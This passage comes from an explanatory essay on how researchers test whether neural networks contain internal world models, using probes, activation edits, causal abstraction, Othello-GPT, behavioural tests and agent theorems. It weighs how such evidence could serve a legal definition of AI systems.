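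A failed probe is even harder to interpret, because the network may represent the information in another form. Suppose a network places the twelve months evenly around a perfect circle. A linear probe that predicts the month's number from its position on the circle can reach an *R*² of only about 0.63, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but eleven apart as numbers. A probe that predicts the position on the circle would reach an *R*² of 1 on the same network.

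Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Kutluozen and colleagues note that this can make a linear probe fail even when the underlying code is linear. They conclude that probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient" evidence for a linear representation. Probes can also miss information because they read activations at a less informative position in the text. Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the dates of headlines more accurately from activations at a full stop after the headline than from activations at its last word.

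Researchers can make it more plausible that a network lacks a piece of information by trying more layers and more kinds of probe without finding it. They can prove that the information is absent only in special cases. For example, a network whose camera records no colour cannot contain the colour of the light in front of it.

### Simplicity and accuracy as legal choices

Li and colleagues' definition fits the federal wording fairly well. The camera image corresponds to what a system perceives, and *M* to the model into which it abstracts its perceptions. The "causal" condition roughly matches the phrase about using model inference to formulate options. A probe could therefore help to show that a system abstracts its perceptions into a model, but not that it uses the model.

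Someone would still have to decide how accurate the probe must be. Li and colleagues say that what counts as a good enough approximation depends on context, and observe that some researchers accept results well short of perfect if they are clearly better than chance. That is reasonable in science, where readers can weigh a score for themselves, but a statutory test has to produce a yes or a no. The scores for places worldwide show how much the answer depends on the threshold, though they come from slightly different sets of test places.

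| Source of the predicted coordinates | *R*² | Passes at 0.75 | Passes at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | No | No |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 | Yes | No |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| Each place's country, and nothing else | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of 0.90 would separate two models that differ mainly in size, and a list of countries would also meet it. A fixed table of numbers, with no network, would meet a threshold of 0.75. The choice of subject matters just as much, because Llama-2-70B scores 0.91 on the world and 0.36 on New York.

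The result can also depend on which kinds of probe are permitted. Hewitt and Liang tested whether probes could use ELMo's representations to identify which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The simpler probe was right 89.0% of the time and a nonlinear one 92.3%. If the law required 90% accuracy, ELMo would pass only with the nonlinear probe. But that probe did better on random labels, at 93.0%, so a court that also required positive selectivity (higher accuracy on the real labels than on random ones) would have to reject its result.

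Each of these choices is scientifically defensible, so an expert for either side could argue for the one that suits her client. A company that wanted to fall outside the law's scope would propose linear probes and a high threshold. A regulator could try many probes and layers until one met the threshold. One safeguard is to fix the method before anyone sees the test results, as Barenholtz did when he chose layers without using the test data. Another is to report results from several kinds of probe. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) does this for simulated pendulums and carts, giving the errors of linear and nonlinear probes relative to a control with shuffled targets.

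Legislators could write such choices into a statute or leave them to a regulator. They would also have to say who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that had to prove that an internal world model existed could at least begin with a successful probe, but a company that had to prove there was none could rarely do so, even if many probes failed.

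## Experiments that change a network's internal states

A probe can't show that a network uses the fact the probe detects, so researchers also change the network's activations and check whether the output changes as predicted.

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which were favourable. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable so closely that its value alone could be used to sort film reviews into positive and negative with about 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by holding this "sentiment neuron" at one extreme or the other while it generated text.

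The neuron therefore carries information about sentiment and affects the output. It is less clear whether the neuron is a model. Its activation is a single number that rises and falls with the tone of a text, much as the metal strip in a thermostat bends with temperature. Dretske's theory counts the strip as a representation, but structural theories do not, because they require something with more parts.

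### How researchers edit activations

The simplest edit is steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers *v* to the activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The direction *v* often comes from a probe, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. Experiments on introspection use the same technique. Another edit, ablation, replaces some activations with zero or their average to test whether the network can work without them.

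Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses it to test her hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers as schoolchildren do, by carrying a one when the last digits sum to more than nine.

1. She runs the model on "27 and 64", the base input. The last digits sum to 11, so there is a one to carry, and the answer is 91.
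2. She runs it on "18 and 11", the source input, where there is nothing to carry, and records the activations that she thinks store the carry.
3. She runs the base input again, but replaces those activations with the recorded ones.
4. She lets the remaining layers finish. If she has found the carry, the model should now answer 81.

Researchers also call this an interchange intervention. Its advantage over steering is that the network produces each copied value for some input, but the mixture of old and new values may still be unlike anything that occurs in normal use.

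### Matching a network to an algorithm

The prediction of 81 came from an algorithm, the schoolchild's method, with its "carry" variable changed. Causal abstraction generalises this idea. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For swaps between a base input *b* and a source input *s*, the requirement is

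*N*(*b*, *h* ← *hₛ*) = *A*(*b*, *v* ← *vₛ*)

The left side is the network's output on *b* when some of its activations take their values from *s*. The right side is the algorithm's output on *b* when its variable *v* takes its value from *s*. Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of input pairs on which the two sides agree.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the example of a tiny network that receives four binary digits. The network is compared with an algorithm that checks whether the first two digits are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and outputs "yes" if the two checks have the same result. In the network, one neuron computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are zero exactly when the first two digits are equal, so this pair of neurons corresponds to the first check. On the input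 1, 1, 0, 0, both checks succeed and the output is "yes". If a researcher replaces the pair's values with those from the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the network's output changes to "no", just as the algorithm's output would if its first check failed.

A trained network seldom represents a variable in neurons used for nothing else. Researchers therefore use an alignment map *φ*, usually a rotation, to express the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and then reverse the map. Distributed alignment search trains *φ* to make the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible.

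How the network's parts are matched to the algorithm's variables matters as much as whether the two respond alike. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm respond alike to matching interventions, this may not show where in the network each variable is.

This is researchers' most exact version of the internal-structure reading. If the algorithm that best describes a driving network includes a variable for the colour of the traffic light, and the network responds to swaps of its internal states as that algorithm predicts, an expert could reasonably testify that the network abstracts its camera images into a model and uses the model to choose an action.

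### A network that learned Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves depend on the colours of discs across the board, which depend on the whole game so far.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares that the players chose, without a board or the rules. After training, its first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, and it still made errors only 0.02% of the time,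 so the network had not simply memorised games.

They then used probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network's activations. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board state itself.

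The edits were meant to test this. Li and colleagues picked a square and calculated which small change to the activations *x* would bring the probe's reading closer to a board *B*′ with a different disc there:

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from *B*′. They repeated the step and let the network predict the next move. If *B*′ allowed ten legal moves, they took the network's ten likeliest moves and counted both the illegal ones among them and the legal ones missing.

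Over 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case after the edit, compared with 2.68 for its predictions without the edit, scored against the same edited boards. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the network made even fewer errors, 0.06 per case compared with 2.59. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because the training games could not have included examples of legal moves on an impossible board.

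Li and colleagues had to edit five layers in a row to get these results, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. Three of the same researchers later noted in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that editing a single layer still had some effect. They suggest that the network builds its model of the board over several layers and uses it along the way, so that reading such a model may require only one layer while controlling it requires more.

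### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they looked for black and white discs, while Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed weighted sum of the activations can turn "mine" into "black". Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. An expert who had relied on the first linear probes would have wrongly testified that the network had no simple record of the board.

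Editing is much easier with a linear code. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. The table includes the two earlier results for comparison.

| Edit | Errors per case | Errors without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a colour by repeated small steps | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| The same, on impossible boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Change a colour by adding a direction | 0.10 | 2.72 |
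| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Change a colour late in the game | 0.11 | 1.99 |

However, the board does not explain everything the network does. If the network always worked out the board first and the legal moves second, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. In the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared earlier. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one route to an answer, including shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. The late-game edits still worked, so the network was still using the board.

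### A collection of local rules

Later work examined how the network computes the state of the board. One neuron fires when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's record of the board towards the opponent owning B4, C4 and D4. This rule of thumb can fail because it does not check who owned D4 before the move. It also covers only one part of the board, whereas a person who understood the game would apply the same rule everywhere.

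Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched systematically for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

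Singh and colleagues then tested the rules by ablation, which means switching neurons off. A move can be legal because of discs along a diagonal or along a row. If certain neurons detect the diagonal, switching them off should matter only when the diagonal makes the move legal. For the 48 squares outside the centre, switching them off reduced the move's probability by more than 90% in 34% of cases where the diagonal made it legal, and in 8% of cases where another line did. The neurons evidently do roughly what the trees describe. But even when the diagonal made the move legal, its probability usually did not fall that far, so Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

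It is fair to object that a network made of local rules has no model of Othello if a model must include the general rules by which the world changes. The objection is weaker against the claim that the network has a model of the *board*. A sailor who estimates her position by rules of thumb still marks it on her chart and steers by it. The federal phrase "abstract such perceptions into models" does not rule out abstracting by rules of thumb.

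More recent experiments suggest that a network's representation of the board is also fairly independent of the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of games that share a board but have different rules. In one variant, players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Edits to the board representation during a different game worked almost as well with probes trained on standard Othello as with probes trained on that game.

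They also trained a network on two copies of Othello, one of which used scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two copies looked unrelated at first, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions given the same treatment. The network had learned one arrangement of squares and connected two sets of names to it. This is close to what Gładziejewski and Miłkowski mean by a structure that a system exploits.

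Some opening sequences are legal under two sets of rules but lead to a different board under each. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the network's middle layers that tracks which game is being played. They could change which rules the network applied by steering this mechanism.

### Any network, any algorithm

The alignment maps used in causal abstraction can be too powerful. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it.

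The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. After a swap, the coordinates come partly from the base input and partly from the source, a combination the network would not normally produce. Nothing constrains which activations the map converts that combination into. One can therefore work out what the algorithm would answer in each case and choose a map that produces activations leading the network to that answer. This builds the algorithm into the map, so the network only has to satisfy the assumptions above.

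This is a causal version of Newman's objection. Requiring a system to *use* the shared structure does not answer the objection if the map is unrestricted, because we can then choose a map that makes the system appear to use that structure.

Sutter and colleagues trained maps because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the person who isn't giving. With a flexible nonlinear map, language models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100% of swaps, even though they had not learned to complete sentences or do anything else.

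One reply is to allow only simple maps. On the same task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose during training roughly as the model's ability did. Another reply is to test on new kinds of input. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the flexible map failed. Both replies help, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Networks seem to store some facts nonlinearly, and an expert who permits only linear maps will miss them.

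### Edits that create a connection

The 2026 paper with the addition example shows that even linear maps can mislead. Its simplest case concerns English grammar. A competent language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Nothing in the model connects the subject's gender to a plural verb, but a patching experiment can make it look as if something does.

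Suppose one direction in the activations records gender, with −1 for the man and +1 for the woman. Another controls the verb, which is singular when the value is negative and plural when it is positive. Both sentences have −0.5 in this second direction, so their activations are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Now suppose the map treats the diagonal between the two directions as a single variable, and a researcher copies that variable from the woman's sentence into the man's. The sentences differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the man's activations gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. The verb changed because the researcher's map combined the gender difference between the inputs with the direction the network uses to control the verb, although the network itself did not connect them.

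Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can find one whenever some direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. In Pythia, a language model, they trained a map that made gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

That result is implausible, but a model could plausibly carry a one when it adds. Earlier researchers had used rotations to look for the carry in a Llama model and failed to find it. Sutter and colleagues found an apparent carry with a slightly more flexible linear map. Swapping this signal between inputs largely had the predicted effect, but the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. Removing both directions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 99.1%. They could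 also use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which would make no sense if it were a carry.

This does not prove that the model never carries, since it might store the carry nonlinearly, and networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the apparent discovery from patching was probably an artefact.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier warned that edits can work through pathways that are dormant in normal use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that have no effect on the output, so an edit along them isn't necessarily misleading. They added that their explanations still predicted and controlled the network's behaviour. That is a good defence if the aim is control, but the warning has more force for a court applying the internal-structure reading, because the court would want to know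 what the network does when nobody edits it.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained very small networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

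In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the researchers found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in more than 500 ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the search on many small networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

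These networks are tiny, and the problem might be less severe in larger ones. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer rival explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that worked. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should have to show why.

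They also consider the reply that an explanation need only be useful, in which case it doesn't matter if there are several. For a statutory test, whether it matters depends on what the explanations have in common. If every explanation of a driving network includes the position of the car ahead, a court can find that the network models that position without choosing between them. But suppose one explanation of a lender's network includes an estimate of the applicant's future income, while another has the network computing the score directly from her details. If both explanations pass every experimental test, the experiments don't settle whether the network models her future income.

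### Why the Othello evidence holds up better

These objections apply less to the Othello-GPT experiments than to distributed alignment search. Distributed alignment search trains its map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's, which is the result it is meant to establish. The Othello-GPT probes were trained only to read the board, not to produce legal moves, so training had little opportunity to create a false connection between the two. A direction that happened to affect some unrelated output might still have misled the researchers once or twice, but it is very unlikely to have done so across a thousand boards, each with its own set of legal moves. Edits also succeeded on impossible boards and with probes from other games, which makes a coincidence even less likely.

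An expert defending an intervention in court could copy this design by fixing the direction of the edit before looking at its effect on the output. She could also run the whole procedure on an untrained network, where it should fail, and on different kinds of inputs from those she used to develop it. If she claims that the network relies on a state, she should show that removing that state impairs the network's performance.

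An edit that has no effect is weaker evidence. Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers before Othello-GPT's predictions changed. They suggest this may be because of information from unedited layers or the network's ability to repair its own computations. A company could therefore edit a state in one layer of its product, see no change and wrongly conclude that the product does not use that state.

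Othello also has the advantage that everyone agrees on the true state of the board. Most legal cases lack this advantage, because most of what a commercial language model does has no agreed correct answer to check against.

### Circuits in commercial models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tried to trace whole chains of internal steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older commercial models. They approximated parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret, then drew a diagram of how those components affect one another for a given prompt. They checked the diagram by editing the original model.

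One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The diagram included an intermediate step for Texas, which the prompt did not mention. When the researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". In another case, a model writing a rhyming couplet had activations for a possible rhyme word before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model ended the line differently.

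The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured just a small part of what the model was doing. Singh and colleagues point out that such approximations are also hard to evaluate, because nobody knows which features a large language model really uses.

The burden of proof therefore matters here, as it does with probes. One well-controlled example, such as the Texas experiment, could be enough to show that a product contains and uses *some* internal model. But a company would have to explain nearly everything the product does to show that it contains none.

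## Tests of behaviour and theorems about competent agents

Behavioural tests, unlike probes and edits, don't require access to a network's activations, which a company may refuse to give. They can show whether a network responds as it would if it kept track of the world, but not where it stores a fact.

### A machine with three states

One example is a vending machine that holds at most two cans and starts full. Each event is either a sale, which removes one can, or a refill, which brings the machine back to two. The machine's state is the number of cans in it.

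| Cans | Sale possible next | Refill possible next | Two sales in a row possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a network learns to predict the next event from lists of events alone, without seeing the cans. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, provides two checks. First, histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. "Sale, refill" and "sale, sale, refill" both leave two cans, so the network should allow the same events after either. Second, histories that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation. "Refill" leaves two cans and "sale" leaves one, so only "refill" can be followed by two sales.

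A test of the next event alone would miss this difference, because a sale and a refill are both possible with either one can or two. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. In their version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no record of the board.

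They therefore score longer continuations. A network permits a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, such as 1%. The compression score takes pairs of histories that lead to the same state and measures the share of pairs for which the network permits the same continuations after both histories.

For histories that lead to different states, let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are possible after the first history but not the second. With two cans and one can, *B* contains only "sale, sale". Let *D* be the set of continuations that the network permits after the first history but not the second. Then

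distinction recall = |*B* ∩ *D*| / |*B*|

where the bars mean the number of continuations in a set. Distinction precision runs the other way. It is the share of the network's own shortest distinguishing continuations that really are possible only after the first history.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these scores to three networks trained on routes through a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first network learned from shortest routes, the second from shortest routes on maps whose distances were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, all three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time.

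The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to the destination.

| Test | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
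| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first two networks could plan a route but usually couldn't recover from being pushed off it. The network trained on random walks is harder to judge. It coped well with detours, but half the time it allowed different continuations after two routes that led to the same place. When the researchers drew the map implied by its routes, it had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so random errors alone don't explain the faults in the network's map.

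The compression score is strict, because a single continuation can make a pair fail, and it depends on the threshold. It can still reveal differences that other tests miss. Othello-GPT scored well on compression and distinction when trained on random games, but poorly when trained on championship games. The two versions had scored about the same on probes and next-move tests.

These networks are small and now old, and later work suggests that some of their faults came from the training method. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several steps ahead instead of one. This made the networks' activations more similar after different histories that shared a future, but it also encouraged illegal shortcuts. In a toy example, the only routes in the training data were A–C–E and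 B–D–E. Because C and D both lead to E, a model that predicted two steps ahead also learned a nonexistent connection from A to D. Additionally training the network to match its own later activations reduced such errors and made it more robust on the Manhattan routes.

### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a gravitational force, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Both accounts predict where a planet will go next, but Newton's also applies to other problems.

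In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned anything like Newton's theory. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999. They then made 100 copies of the network and trained each a little further on 100 examples of a new task. The correct answers in each task depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the planets' motion in Newton's theory.

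If the network organised orbits by those quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

The researchers also trained the network to predict the strength of the force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

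The same method gave poor results for Othello. The researchers scored whether retrained copies gave the same answer for histories with the same board, and different answers for histories with different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained network with the same architecture scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not raised either score. The trained networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike.

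In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit result partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned codes with an *R*² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances and forces.

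Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the networks could use.

| Past positions available | *R*² for forces | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history, a network encoded the orbit much as Kepler described it and also predicted more accurately. A network that fails a test for Newton's model may therefore still have a model of the orbit. However, Liu and colleagues used probes and did not test whether their networks would apply forces to new tasks, which was the question in the 2025 study.

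Using the 2025 method as legal evidence also raises a difficulty. The method trains the network further, which changes its weights, so it tests altered copies rather than the product itself. Vafa and colleagues present it as a test of how a network learns. A company could reasonably object that a statute about what its system contains doesn't cover how the system would change if retrained.

### Chess against an opponent that looks for mistakes

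In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks on lists of moves, combining six sets of games with four training methods. They then kept each network fixed and searched for inputs that would make it fail. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample shows that a network is unsound.

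Their strongest opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. After the moves so far, *s*, it plays the legal move *a* that maximises

max *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*)

where *b* ranges over Black's illegal replies and *M* is the probability the network gives each one. The opponent wins if the network plays an illegal move. It needs the network's output probabilities but not its activations.

None of the networks was sound. Those trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. But a network trained on 10 million random games played an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, starting from 1,000 different openings, and in 67% of games against random legal moves.

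A network trained on 16 million human games had a much lower failure rate, just under 40% against the strongest opponent, when the test games began with openings from its training data. When they began with 30 random legal moves by each player, the rate rose to 86%. The researchers suggest that the network had looked reliable because its moves kept leading to familiar positions.

This is good evidence that the networks had not learned the exact rules of chess, but soundness is a demanding standard for having a model, since a map with one missing street is still a map. If a statute required a system to model its environment, a court would have to decide how many errors the system could make and whether to count errors that only a determined opponent can provoke.

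### What the good regulator theorem proves

Tests can sample only some of a system's behaviour. A theorem might do better by proving that any system that behaves well enough must contain a model. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, often summarised by the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

Conant and Ashby's regulator is meant to keep an outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby actually proved that, under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must follow a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model.

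This is a very weak sense of "model", since the mapping can assign the same action to every state. For example, a drain that is always open keeps a basin empty however hard it rains. The drain is a perfect regulator because the outcome never varies, but nothing about it corresponds to the rain. A thermostat also has a model in this sense. If a court adopted this definition, the theorem would help to establish that almost any working controller contains a model, but only because the definition is so broad.

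### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove something more substantial by showing how to calculate a world model from an agent's choices alone. In their theorem, a world model is an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

Suppose a robot vacuum sometimes slips when it tries to drive onto a rug, and an engineer wants to know how often it succeeds. She gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can beep first and then get onto the rug in at most *k* of its next 100 attempts, or flash a light first and then succeed in more than *k*. The vacuum can't control how often it slips, so its first action shows which result its policy treats as more likely. If it flashes when *k* is below 70 and beeps when *k* is 70 or more, its chance of success is probably about 70%.

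The theorem covers agents that are good at such goals. The depth of a goal is the number of steps that the agent must achieve in order. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. The error in the estimate *P̂* then satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.1, the upper bound on the error falls from about 0.05 when *n* is 201 to about 0.015 when *n* is 2,001. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore encode more accurate information about their environments.

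The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent must see the whole state and choose without randomness. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, the method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. A credit scorecard, one of the products at the edge of the legal definitions, produces one score and pursues no sequence of goals, so the theorem is no reason to think that it contains a world model.

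An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt concerns agents that cope with changes in their environment. The forum post *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition that, to keep control of an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must take account of what causes the outcome, what causes those causes, and so on. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

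### Replies to the theorem

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that real agents are not competent at every task. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and decides without randomness from its current state alone, then for any fixed *δ* below 1, the guarantee fails for some sufficiently deep goal.

They therefore replace the general guarantee with one for individual transitions, such as driving onto the rug. If an agent passes their tests for a transition, the error in its estimated probability is at most

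(1/(2(*n* + 1)) + *δP*(1 − *P*)) / (1 − 2*δ*)

for *δ* below 0.5. A web-shopping agent might earn a certificate for the checkout form and not for the rest of the site. For transitions that fail the tests, Lu and colleagues show that a model constructed to fit the agent's behaviour must differ from the real environment. One practical drawback is that their procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so an examiner has to know that probability already.

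*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and to environments they can only partly observe. This version applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes admits that this is odd, and explains that the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. In the proof, the best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. The agent needs the right probability to make that choice, but it doesn't have to keep track of which state it is in.

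A robot vacuum that could place good bets about a rug but never registered whether it was on one would have a world model in the theorem's sense. It would not have the kind of state that researchers looked for in Othello-GPT, an internal state corresponding to the current board.

### The lookup-table objection

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse perfectly just by looking up each conversation in a list. If a system could behave perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model, perfect behaviour would not prove that a system has one.

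The theorem of Richens and colleagues can apply to such a machine, because they define an agent as any mapping from histories and goals to actions, and a table is such a mapping. If a table listed the right action for every history and goal, the theorem would imply that the table contains a world model.

Suppose the vacuum with a lookup table had one for every possible destination, not just its charger. The tables would contain all the information in a floor plan, and an engineer could work out where the walls are from the detours. But the vacuum would never combine entries or try out a route before taking it, so it would still have no model in Craik's sense, nor in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's. Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan, a distinction they acknowledge.

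The usual reply is that a big enough table is impossible. *What Environment Properties Select Agents for World Modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that an infinite table could imitate an agent but points out that real networks have limited memory. If a taxi driver has two options at each of 50 turns, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible histories from a single starting point, while the largest taxi network had 1.5 billion weights.

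A table arranged by current location and destination would need only about 21 million entries. But the taxi networks receive directions, not locations, so part of the system would have to work out the current location first. That part would have a state that corresponds to the taxi's position, and the system would use that state to look up entries in the table.

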